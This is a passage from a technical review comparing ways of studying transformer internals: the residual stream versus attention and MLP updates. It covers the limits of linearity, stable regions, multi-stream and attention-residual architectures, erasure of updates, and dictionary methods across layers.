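In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. Eliasof calls this minimum a bottleneck and measured the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP to find out what each sublayer contributed there. The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and science, with 480 observations in total. At the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. Attention and the MLP had opposite effects in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

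The two changes in sequence would produce a net fall of less than 2%. A researcher who recorded the stream only once per layer could easily conclude that the layer barely changed the prompt's geometry, and miss the two larger changes that nearly cancelled.

The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The 95% interval is 1.3% to 10.6% for attention and 1.7% to 12.9% for the MLP. Pythia also uses parallel layers, so the "after attention" value is a sum that no part of the model uses as input. Measuring the two updates in the other order might give different percentages.

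The pattern of attention expanding and MLPs compressing may not always hold. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 15 models that process images and text and found almost the opposite. Attention mostly rearranged information within directions already in use, while MLPs added new directions. The studies used different measures and models, and Eliasof's figures apply only at the bottleneck, so both could be right. Both found that the two kinds of update do different things, which a combined record would hide.

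Researchers can also switch off one kind of update at a time. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, removed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from a chosen layer onward in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. They then checked where the model's original first choice for the next token stood in the new ranking. These are some of the results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", with layers numbered from 0:

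| First layer affected | Rank without attention outputs | Rank without MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final choice of token depends more directly on MLPs in this model, while attention mainly organises the context. The rankings support this only when the removal starts early. When it starts at layer 12, removing attention outputs damages the ranking more than removing MLP outputs. The evidence for the MLPs' later role comes from the entropy of the output, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens. Removing MLP outputs from layer 12 onward changed the entropy by 5.0, compared with 0.6 for attention outputs.

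This is exploratory work on one model, with detailed results for only two prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that removing an update may push the stream to values it never normally takes. Wang and colleagues had run into a similar problem in GPT-2, where setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced the outputs with averages.

A head's average output is useful because it shows what the head usually adds. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated this average for each token in the vocabulary in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They treated any departure from the average as computation specific to the context. When they ranked heads by the size of this departure, many heads already known for in-context learning (picking up a pattern from the prompt) were near the top. This method needs each head's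 output separately, since the stream mixes the departures of all the heads.

### Neighbouring states share most of their terms

A further complaint about the residual stream is that its successive values are nearly the same. Suppose every term in the sum has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. After n terms the stream has length √n, and its cosine similarity with the next state is

√(n / (n + 1))

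If all the terms added to the residual stream were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine similarity between successive states would be 0.95 after 10 terms and 0.995 after 100, while the similarity between successive updates would be 0. Real updates vary in length and are not all perpendicular, but successive states still tend to be more similar than successive updates. A measurement that barely changes between layers may therefore reflect the terms the two states share and reveal little about what the layer did.

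Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, turned this complaint into a proposal for building models. They started from the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Instead of the plain sum that a standard transformer gives each layer, the Kimi design uses a weighted one:

input to layer l = α_0 · embedding + α_1 · u_1 + … + α_(l−1) · u_(l−1)

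Here u_i is the update from sublayer i. The weights α are positive, sum to 1, and depend on both the layer and the token. The Kimi Team objects that the standard stream "conflates all earlier layer outputs", so a layer cannot select a particular one.

Luo and colleagues tested whether layers choose better among updates or among cumulative states, which are running totals of those updates. They trained small models with the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B architecture. The largest weight in deep layers was about 0.2 when the candidates were cumulative states and about 0.6 when they were updates. Similar candidates get similar weights, so the layers choosing among cumulative states were largely averaging over them.

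The team also compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard stream | Choosing among cumulative states | Choosing among grouped updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 533 million | 32.00 | 31.75 | 31.16 |
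| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.22 | 32.38 | 31.45 |
| 1.04 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.57 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

Each candidate in the last column is the combined update from a group of sublayers, which saves memory. Keeping every update separate gave slightly lower perplexities (36.83, 31.05 and 29.13) at the three sizes where the team tried it.

The table does not isolate the effect of choosing among separate updates rather than cumulative states. Luo and colleagues describe the Kimi method as choosing among cumulative states, but the formula above shows that its full version already chooses among individual updates. *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) also describe it that way. The middle column comes from Luo and colleagues' own reimplementation, which restarts its running sum at the end of each block of layers, so its candidates overlap less than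 true running totals would. This cumulative version also replaces the stream with its selection, while the better-performing update version adds its selection to an intact stream, so every layer still receives the running total. Much of the gap in perplexity could come from either the different candidates or the different use of the selection.

Even a perfectly controlled result would be evidence about how to train models, and would bear only indirectly on how to interpret them. A layer that selects among earlier vectors benefits when those vectors differ. A probe trained at one depth uses only the stream at that depth, so it is unaffected by how similar the stream was one layer earlier.

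*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that sums the updates from each group of eight sublayers and passes a weighted combination of these sums to later layers. An interpretability researcher who added up all the updates in this model would get a vector that the next layer never receives.

### What an update means without the stream

Defenders of the residual stream reply that an update is meaningful only relative to the state it modifies. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, its direction turns by about 27 degrees. If it has length 100, its direction turns by only about 3 degrees. Later sublayers receive only the direction, so the update could have a large effect on them in the first case and almost none in the second. *Attention Residuals* describes the same problem in training, where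 the stream's length grows with depth and later layers have to learn larger outputs to keep their influence.

The methods for studying updates also rely on the whole stream. Direct logit attribution divides every term by r, which is computed from the whole final stream. Eliasof measured how attention and MLP layers changed the effective rank of the stream, not the effective rank of the updates. Xi and colleagues defined an update's contribution by how it alters the existing representation. This reliance is a good reason to record the stream along with an update, rather than in place of it.

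The name-copying circuit is a stronger example for defenders of studying the residual stream. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy names, which they called backup name movers, began to do so. A researcher comparing updates before and after would find that different heads were now responsible, but one looking only at the final stream would find the same name still being promoted, which is closer to the model's output.

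## The case that the architecture does not settle the choice

Researchers who favor studying the residual stream and those who favor studying attention and MLP outputs start from the same equation, in which the stream is the sum of everything added so far. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that very little follows from this equation. Hewitt accepts that methods such as steering sometimes work, and sets aside whether models represent concepts as directions, but argues that researchers can't cite the transformer's design as a reason to trust such methods and have to judge each one by its results.

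### Linear in what?

A function is linear if doubling its input doubles its output, and if adding two inputs adds their outputs. For any single run, the stream is exactly linear in the updates. Hewitt shows this by making the updates the columns of a matrix and multiplying that matrix by a vector of ones, which adds the updates together.

Most interventions involve a second run, in which the researcher changes something. Suppose they add a vector v to the stream after layer q. If all the later updates stayed as they were, the stream after layer L would move by exactly v. But those updates depend on the stream, so

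new x_L = old x_L + v + (changes in a_(q+1), m_(q+1), …, a_L, m_L)

and the part in brackets has no simple form. Hewitt puts this down mostly to normalisation and the nonlinearity inside each MLP, with attention as a further cause.

Because of normalisation, adding a vector v to the stream can change what the next sublayer receives even along directions at right angles to v. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a component of 6 along a direction for "French". Adding a v of length 10, at right angles to both the stream and that direction, keeps the component at 6 but raises the stream's length to about 14.1. After normalisation rescales the stream, the next sublayer receives a French signal about 29% weaker than it would have without v.

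The MLP's nonlinearity can make the effect of v depend heavily on its size. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when the stream exceeds 2 along u, and each unit of its activation adds 4 along another direction, w. If the stream starts at 0.5 along u, and we ignore normalisation, the results are:

| Added along u | Stream along u | Neuron's activation | Change along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
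| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

A researcher who tried only the smallest change would conclude that u has nothing to do with w. Attention's output also depends on the residual streams at other tokens, so the same v can have different effects in different prompts.

Hewitt then points out that any layered network can be written as a sum. In a network with no residual connections, each layer's output replaces the one before it, but the current state is still a weighted sum of all the outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If being a sum were enough to make a state easy to interpret, the states of these networks would be as easy to interpret as the residual stream.

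This comparison leaves out the direct path that residual connections give v to the final state, which is why v appears as its own term in the equation above. In a network without residual connections, v can affect the final state only by going through every layer in between. But the direct path does not limit the changes in the later updates, which may be much larger than v or may cancel it.

Hewitt also objects to the common description of sublayers as reading linearly from the stream. An MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix, but its later steps are nonlinear. The matrix would still be informative if it mapped some directions to zero, because changes along those directions could not affect the layer's output. But it usually has several times as many rows as the stream has dimensions, so it normally maps no direction to zero.

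The objection is weaker for a single attention head. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head uses 128 each for its queries, keys and values, the architecture provides a useful guarantee that at least 3,712 dimensions of the stream can affect that head only through normalisation.

In the standard pre-norm design, an MLP's update to the residual stream is linear in the activations of its neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the update is the sum of these vectors weighted by the activations (plus a constant in some models). The activations depend nonlinearly on the stream. Hewitt's formula normalises the MLP's output, as Gemma 2 does, so the update is not linear even in the activations.

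### Which arguments survive

Hewitt's argument does not affect two of the reasons for preferring one site, because they do not depend on linearity. The stream is the only channel between layers in a standard transformer whether or not the layers are linear, and the data-processing inequality holds for any function.

Direct logit attribution, the main tool for studying updates, still works for describing a single run, but researchers can't reliably use it to predict the effect of removing a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed.

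This argument is a bigger problem for the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate states. Hewitt argues that the design would justify the logit lens only if the layers between the intermediate state and the final one were linear. The design does guarantee that the logits are linear in the final state after normalisation, but a researcher who wants to read earlier states as words needs separate evidence that this works.

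Hewitt himself offers the best reply to his argument. Residual connections very likely make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, which could be why additive interventions often work reasonably well. If so, the architecture would matter because it influences what models learn. But this is an empirical claim, and it could hold for some models, layers and sizes of change but not others.

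### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

One way to test it is to move the stream gradually from one state to another and measure how the output responds. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

They ran two prompts and recorded the stream at the last token after the first layer. Call these states A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing its state with

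A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the stream after the last layer moved from its normal value. If the rest of the network were linear, this distance would rise in a straight line.

For prompts with different continuations, the final stream changed unevenly as t rose. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B's top predictions were "quiet" and "a". The final stream barely moved at first, then changed abruptly, then barely moved again, and the gap between the two predicted words' scores changed in a similar way. For pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change was close to linear.

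Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream's space is divided into "stable regions", within which small changes have little effect on the output, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. Other researchers call these regions activation plateaus. The evidence that similar prompts share a region comes mainly from six hand-written pairs of prompts, and in larger Qwen2 models the similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike. There is broader evidence that the output changes sharply between regions. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, these changes were sharper in larger models. The team saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

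The result that fits least well with the reply to Hewitt is that training made the response less linear in these experiments. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps emerged and sharpened as training went on. The response could still be additive over smaller changes or fewer layers, since the team changed the stream after the first layer and measured it after the last.

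The MLPs seem to be mainly responsible for the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, holding every MLP output at its average over the interpolation removes the plateaus, while doing the same to attention outputs has little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm has almost the same plateaus. Of the causes Hewitt lists, the MLP's nonlinearity therefore looks the most important, at least in this older model.

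A flat stretch does not mean later layers have erased the change. Residual stream vectors usually grow much longer with depth, so a difference carried unchanged from the first layer could still look tiny compared with the distance between two final states. The intermediate states are also artificial mixtures that the model may never produce from real text.

A small intervention with no effect is weak evidence that a site doesn't matter, because a larger one might cross a boundary. This applies to attention and MLP outputs as much as to the residual stream. Janiak and colleagues altered only the stream, so their results don't show which site responds more smoothly.

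### Designs with a different sum

Hewitt's comparison treats a standard transformer and a network without residual connections as two ways of weighting the same list of earlier outputs. *Attention Residuals* compares designs in a similar way, by working out how much weight each sublayer's input gives to the embedding and to every earlier update. Several recent designs use weights other than ones and zeros:

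| Design | Weights on earlier terms | What later sublayers can draw on, per token |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | 1 on the latest, 0 on the rest | The latest output |
| Standard stream | All 1 | One running total |
| Hyper-Connections | Learned, can be negative | Several parallel streams |
| mHC | Learned, never negative | Several parallel streams |
| Full Attention Residuals | Learned, positive, sum to 1 | The embedding and every earlier update |
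| Block Attention Residuals | As above, but shared within each finished block | The embedding, a total for each finished block and the current block's partial total |

Every row describes a weighted sum, but the standard design is the only one in which each sublayer receives the plain running total that most interpretability tools assume.

#### Several streams

The idea of running several streams side by side with learned connections comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*. The team, at the Chinese company ByteDance, wanted the model to learn how strongly to connect its layers. The model starts with n copies of the embedding, x_1 to x_n. At each sublayer it computes

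input = g_1 x_1 + … + g_n x_n

new x_j = (B_j1 x_1 + … + B_jn x_n) + c_j · update

The weights g determine the sublayer's input, the matrix B mixes the streams, and the weights c distribute the sublayer's output among them. All are learned, and in the dynamic version they vary with the current contents of the streams. After the last layer, the model sums the streams and applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. With one stream and every weight set to 1, the model is an ordinary transformer.

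Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B on 500 billion tokens. The version with learned weights and only one stream had a slightly higher validation loss than the standard design, 2.819 against 2.811, but using four streams lowered the loss to 2.781. The inputs to neighbouring layers were also less alike than in a standard model, which weakens the objection that successive states of the stream are nearly the same.

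The mixing caused problems at larger scale. Anything added early is multiplied by the matrix B at every later sublayer, so its final weight depends on a long product of matrices. DeepSeek's *mHC* reports that this product amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. The paper's version, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections, requires the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. The model enforces this approximately by alternately rescaling the rows and columns 20 times.

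The constraint cut the largest amplification to about 1.6. Matrices that met the constraint exactly would keep it at 1 and preserve the total of the streams, but in practice the total can drift somewhat over many layers. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the same model with a standard residual stream.

In a model with several residual streams, "the residual stream" could mean the full set of streams, their total, or the weighted combination that a particular sublayer receives. In a standard transformer these are all the same vector, but here they can differ. Suppose there are two streams, and the first has a signal of 4 along the direction u while the second has none. The total is 4, but a sublayer that weights the streams 0.9 and 0.1 receives 3.6, and one that weights them 0.1 and 0.9 receives 0.4. Only the full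 set contains everything that later layers can use.

#### Choosing among earlier updates

Attention Residuals, the Kimi Team's design, goes further by replacing the running total with a weighted average of the embedding and earlier updates. To set the weights, the model normalises each of these candidates, takes its dot product with a learned vector specific to the receiving sublayer, and applies softmax to the resulting scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Because the next sublayer uses a different learned vector, it may weight the same candidates differently.

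In a standard transformer, a vector v added to the stream stays there for all later layers. In the full version of Attention Residuals, if a researcher adds v to one sublayer's input, the next sublayer's input is a new average of the stored updates, which do not include the altered input. The vector can therefore affect later layers only through the first sublayer's update, much as in Hewitt's network without residual connections.

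The researcher could add v to a stored update instead. Each later sublayer would then receive its own fraction of v, but the addition would also change the update's score, and therefore that fraction. Patching has a related problem. In a standard transformer, replacing the stream at every token after one layer determines everything that follows. With Attention Residuals, layer 21 can use an early update that layer 20 gave almost no weight, so a researcher would have to replace the whole store of updates.

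The block version, which needs fewer resources to run, still sums updates as usual within each block. The Kimi Team's largest test model had 48 billion parameters and nine blocks of six sublayers each. It scored 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.9 for a standard version trained the same way.

*Attention Residuals* reports that, in a 16-layer model, each sublayer usually gave the most learned weight to the output of the one just before it. The embedding kept some weight throughout the model, and attention layers drew on a wider range of depths than MLPs did. A researcher could use these weights to find out which earlier updates a layer depends on, which a standard transformer does not reveal so directly. But a large weight doesn't prove that the layer makes much use of what it receives.

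#### Released models

Some of the largest open models now use these designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, which has four streams.

According to its release announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, and the announcement's diagram shows the block version. Moonshot published the model's weights in July 2026 and those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Raschka describes a new attention mechanism in 24 of K3.1 Pro's 93 layers but mentions no change to the residual path, which suggests that the model still uses Attention Residuals. The older Kimi Linear is not a smaller substitute for researchers to study, because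 its released version uses ordinary addition. Moonshot trained the version with Attention Residuals as a separate experiment, according to Raschka's guide to *Attention Residuals*.

### What researchers have found inside these models

Interpretability research on models with several streams has only just begun. *Ablate and Rescue* tests what each stream contributes, using adapted versions of existing methods, including activation patching and removing chosen streams.

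Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, traced how language models use their streams. They found that after an early stage, the mixing matrix often stays close to the identity, so the streams exchange little. One dominant stream carried most of the signal and most of the interpretable features, and the models behaved more like ordinary transformers than their design suggests. A researcher might therefore learn a good deal by finding the dominant stream and treating it as the residual stream. That approach may stop working, because they also found that starting the streams off differently from one another reduced the dominance and improved performance.

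Researchers disagree about how much the mixing matters. *mHC* reports that it accounts for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from Hyper-Connections. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites later work in which removing the mixing largely preserved the model's quality. The two findings may be compatible, because the DeepSeek team added the mixing before the other learned weights, so any gain that either could have produced was credited to the mixing. If models can do without the mixing, they are easier to interpret, because each stream is then the embedding plus a weighted sum of updates, with nothing moving between streams.

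*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams towards different objectives and studies how information then flows through the layers. In such a model, which stream researchers study could matter as much as whether they study a stream or the updates.

There is less work on Attention Residuals. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) examines unusually large activations and the tokens and layers that attract a large share of the weight. It also proposes a variant of softmax that lets a layer give some of its weight to nothing. It does not address what the vectors represent. As of December 2026, no published study appears to use probes, patching or sparse autoencoders to compare sites in a model with Attention Residuals, although the Kimi K3 model weights are available to anyone with the hardware to run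 them.

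## Does the stream keep what is written to it?

Every update remains a term in the residual stream's sum, but a later layer can cancel it. We therefore can't tell from the equation whether the stream at layer 40 still contains what layer 3 contributed. Researchers have had to measure this, and the answer depends on what "accumulated" means.

| Sense of "accumulated" | Test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
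| Present in the sum | Does the stream still have a component along the update? | A later layer cancels it |
| Linearly readable | Can a linear probe recover the information at this depth? | Other features interfere, or the information has moved to another direction |
| Still used | Does removing it change later updates or the output? | Later layers no longer respond to it |

Suppose layer 3 adds 5 along a direction u to mark a passage as a joke. If layer 10 adds −5 along u, it cancels the signal. If layer 10 also adds 5 along another direction, w, a new probe trained after layer 10 can find the signal, but a probe trained at layer 3 can't. If no later layer responds to w, the signal may remain easy to find in those layers without affecting what the model does.

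### Updates that later layers cancel

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components free up space in the stream by removing what earlier ones added. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. In this process, which they call erasure, one component adds a vector, others use it, and a later component adds roughly its negative.

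To measure how much of a head's output b is left in the stream x, they used the projection ratio

(x · b) / (b · b)

which is 1 when the stream contains b in full and 0 when it has nothing along b. For one head in the first layer, the median ratio over 300 samples of text was about 1 once the head had added its output, and it stayed there through the second layer. After the third layer's attention it was 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads had added vectors pointing against the first head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

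The six heads might have cancelled the first head's output by coincidence. To test this, the team subtracted that output from the input those heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the cancellation was a response to the first head's output.

This is a problem for direct logit attribution, which credits each update with a share of a token's score. One of the team's prompts was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head's output happens to line up with the unembedding vector for "bottom", so the method credits the head with helping. But when the team replaced the head's input with 300 different unrelated texts, its credit stayed the same, so the head was not using the prompt to work out the answer. The team found the same pattern for three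 other prompts, while the credit of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under the same test.

On random text, the erasing heads cancelled about 0.61 units of credit for every unit the first head received. The attributions still add up to the right total, but the first head's entry alone overstates its influence. The stream after the third layer gives a better idea of what reaches the output.

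That result comes from one head in one small model. The evidence for larger models is broader but weaker. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten maths problems. After a few early layers, the similarity was negative for most of the first half of the network, which the researchers interpret as removing features. Around the middle it became positive, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream.

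You can't tell from a negative cosine which earlier update a layer is removing, or whether it is removing a whole feature. Csordás and colleagues note that superposition complicates the interpretation, and that a layer that erases one feature while adding a new one at right angles to the stream would appear to only erase.

### Signals that fade without being cancelled

An early signal can also lose influence while its size stays the same, because the stream vector gets longer and later sublayers read a normalised copy of it. If the vector grows from length 10 to length 100, the signal becomes ten times weaker for those sublayers. Updates at right angles to the current vector lengthen it because the squared lengths add, and updates that point partly along it lengthen it faster. Only updates that consistently pointed against it would prevent growth.

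Late updates have the same problem. A model could learn to make them bigger, but Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, give two reasons why this is hard. Larger outputs need larger weights, and most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Normalisation also removes the stream's length from the layer's input. If one token's stream has length 50 and another's 200, the layer can only learn a compromise size for its update, which will be too large for the first and too small for the second.

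Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of updates relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network. The updates then became much smaller around the middle, especially those from attention. The updates grew again only in the last few layers.

Figliolia and Millidge tried a design that stores the stream's length separately and rescales each update to turn the stream's direction by a controlled amount. Streams in their standard models grew up to 120 times as long as in the new design. The new models also had lower training loss, with the largest improvements in the deepest ones. This suggests that late updates in standard transformers are weak partly as a side effect of addition, and not only because the model has finished its computation by then.

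### One dictionary for every layer

If the stream only accumulated features, a feature that became active at layer 5 should still be active at layer 6. Tim Lawson and colleagues expected to find this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They used a single autoencoder for all layers, so each feature has the same direction at every layer.

The team worked mainly with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and checked the results on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The autoencoders had 64 features for every dimension of the stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model, and used only 32 of them to describe each vector. They reconstructed the stream about as well as autoencoders trained on a single layer.

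Over a sample of 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, most were active at only one. To measure this, the team treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. If a feature is active only at layer 5 for half of its tokens and only at layer 15 for the other half, its variance is 25 over all tokens but zero for any one token.

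Real features came close to this extreme. Over all tokens, the typical variance in a feature's depth was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so features were spread widely over the network. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's overall variance. The same direction appeared at different depths for different tokens, and it rarely lasted for many layers.

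Lawson and colleagues attribute this mostly to representation drift, in which the directions that encode a given piece of information change from layer to layer. They add that growing changes to the stream may also contribute. If drift were the only cause, translating every layer into a common format should have made features last much longer. When the team tried this with the tuned lens, a learned correction for each layer, features spread over somewhat more layers for a single token but over fewer layers in the sample as a whole. This doesn't rule out drift, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's predictions and may not align everything else in the stream.

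Some features seem to drift more than others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to one particular token with features that respond to several unrelated things. Between the first two layers, the directions of the single-token features matched 10.7 standard deviations better than random pairs of vectors would, compared with 4.0 for the others. A token's identity doesn't depend on context, so there is less need to re-encode it as the model adds context. But the comparison covers only one step at the bottom of the network, where token identity matters most.

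#### How much is due to the autoencoder?

A feature can still be present in the stream when the autoencoder shows it as inactive. The autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest features of each vector and sets the rest to zero, so a feature disappears from the results as soon as 32 others are stronger. The team also rescaled the stream to a standard size before encoding it. This is sensible when layers differ so much in scale, but it makes a signal that keeps its original strength look weaker at each layer as the stream grows.

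Another kind of dictionary, the crosscoder, describes several layers at once with a single set of features. Each feature has its own direction at every layer, which allows for drift. Crosscoders also avoid a problem described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where separate dictionaries duplicate a feature at each layer it stays in the stream. According to Shi and colleagues, crosscoder features typically have sizeable directions at most layers, and the directions turn gradually with depth. This suggests that the stream accumulates what is written to it, though the directions drift.

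But Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that the size of these directions overstates how many layers a feature depends on. They trained crosscoders on the stream at eight depths in four models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They blanked out one layer's input at a time and measured how much each feature's activity changed. Dividing the sum of the eight changes by the largest gives a score of 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. The average score was about 2, while the same calculation using the sizes of the directions gave more than 7.

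Demou and colleagues blame the method, because ordinary crosscoder training doesn't reward a feature for using more than one layer. They made the layers share part of their weights and blanked out random layers during training. Average scores roughly doubled, and reconstruction error fell by 25% to 50%.

A crosscoder can learn to do without one layer's input only if other layers contain much of the same information. The stream must therefore retain much of the information that ordinary dictionaries attribute to only one or two layers. So the Bristol result with multi-layer autoencoders shows that a fixed direction is a poor way to follow information through the network, but it is much weaker evidence that the information itself is short-lived.

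### Why neighbouring states look alike

The Bristol team based its expectation partly on how similar the stream looks from one layer to the next, especially in larger models, but this similarity is poor evidence of what the stream keeps.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much of the similarity comes from addition alone. Their measure, effective depth, estimates how many distinct states a model with L layers passes through:

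effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here ρ(k) is the average similarity between states that are k layers apart, and the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. The effective depth would be L if all the states were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. If the updates are unrelated and equal in size, as in the earlier cosine example, the effective depth is 2L / (L + 1), which is always below 2. A 32-layer model would score 1.94, even though each layer had added something completely new.

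Fifteen of the 16 models tested scored 20% to 44% below this reference value, mostly because real updates resemble one another. Models with random weights had scores of the same order of magnitude as trained ones, so a low effective depth doesn't show that layers are idle. Similar states also don't show that a particular feature has survived, because losing one feature out of thousands between two layers would hardly change how similar the states are.

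#### Correcting for very large values

Cosine similarity has a further weakness, which is that a few very large coordinates can determine almost the whole result. Take two streams with 1,000 entries each. One coordinate is 100 in both, and the other 999 are 1 or −1 at random. The large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product and the rest contribute about zero, so the cosine is roughly

10,000 / (10,000 + 999) = 0.91

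although the streams have nothing else in common.

Subtracting the average vector over a large dataset solves the problem if the coordinate is always 100. Lawson and colleagues did this before comparing layers. But if the coordinate is 80 for half of all tokens and 120 for the other half, subtracting the average leaves −20 or 20, and two tokens from the same half still have a cosine of about 0.29. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the large coordinate down to the same scale as the rest. If the large values lie along a direction spread across many coordinates, researchers can instead remove the top principal component, the direction along which the data vary most.

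Large values can also come from a single token. In many models, the first token in a text has a much longer residual stream vector than the others, so it dominates any average over the passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, its length reaches 310 times the usual level. When Gahtan and colleagues left that token out, the model's score dropped from 24% below the reference value to 41% below. Gemma 3 12B was the only model that scored above the reference, by about 18%, and any of the team's corrections brought it to 27% to 42% below. A researcher who compares the stream with attention or MLP outputs should apply the same corrections to both, or the difference may only reflect which site has the larger outliers.

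### What later layers still use

The most direct way to test whether a model still uses information in the stream is to remove it. At a chosen layer, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's stream with an average over many examples, which contains nothing specific to the prompt, and checked whether the answer changed. On an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the network. After that, replacing the streams made very little difference.

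By the upper layers, later positions have copied the information needed for the answer. The number may still be present at the earlier position, and a probe could well find it there, but the answer no longer depends on that copy. The result was less clear for a question that took two steps of reasoning.

The team also skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how the later layers' updates changed. Those updates changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though both kinds of skip affected the model's output about equally. The later layers seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar division in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that behaved like the earlier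 ones was about the same at every size, and it was no higher on harder tasks or in versions trained to reason at length.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) summarises such findings as evidence that many layers are redundant or make only small adjustments. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, offer a counterweight. Let g_i(h) be everything that layer i adds to a stream h. For a later layer j, they calculate

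g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

which is the part of layer j's update that exists only because layer i ran first. If it is zero, layer j adds the same vector either way. They extend this to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, each time subtracting whatever smaller groups can account for.

They followed seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models through training and measured the size of this joint part relative to the later layer's whole update. For pairs of layers, this ratio rose from 0.30–0.43 at the start to 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six, it rose from at most 0.07 to 0.37–1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because the parts of an update can point in opposing directions, so it should not be read as a percentage. In every model and for every group size, removing the joint part damaged predictions more than removing a random vector of the same length.

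So training makes layers depend more on what the layers just before them added. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama results, because Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, and in the Pythia model they mapped layer by layer, the dependence was concentrated in the early layers.

#### A sorting model that ignores its leftovers

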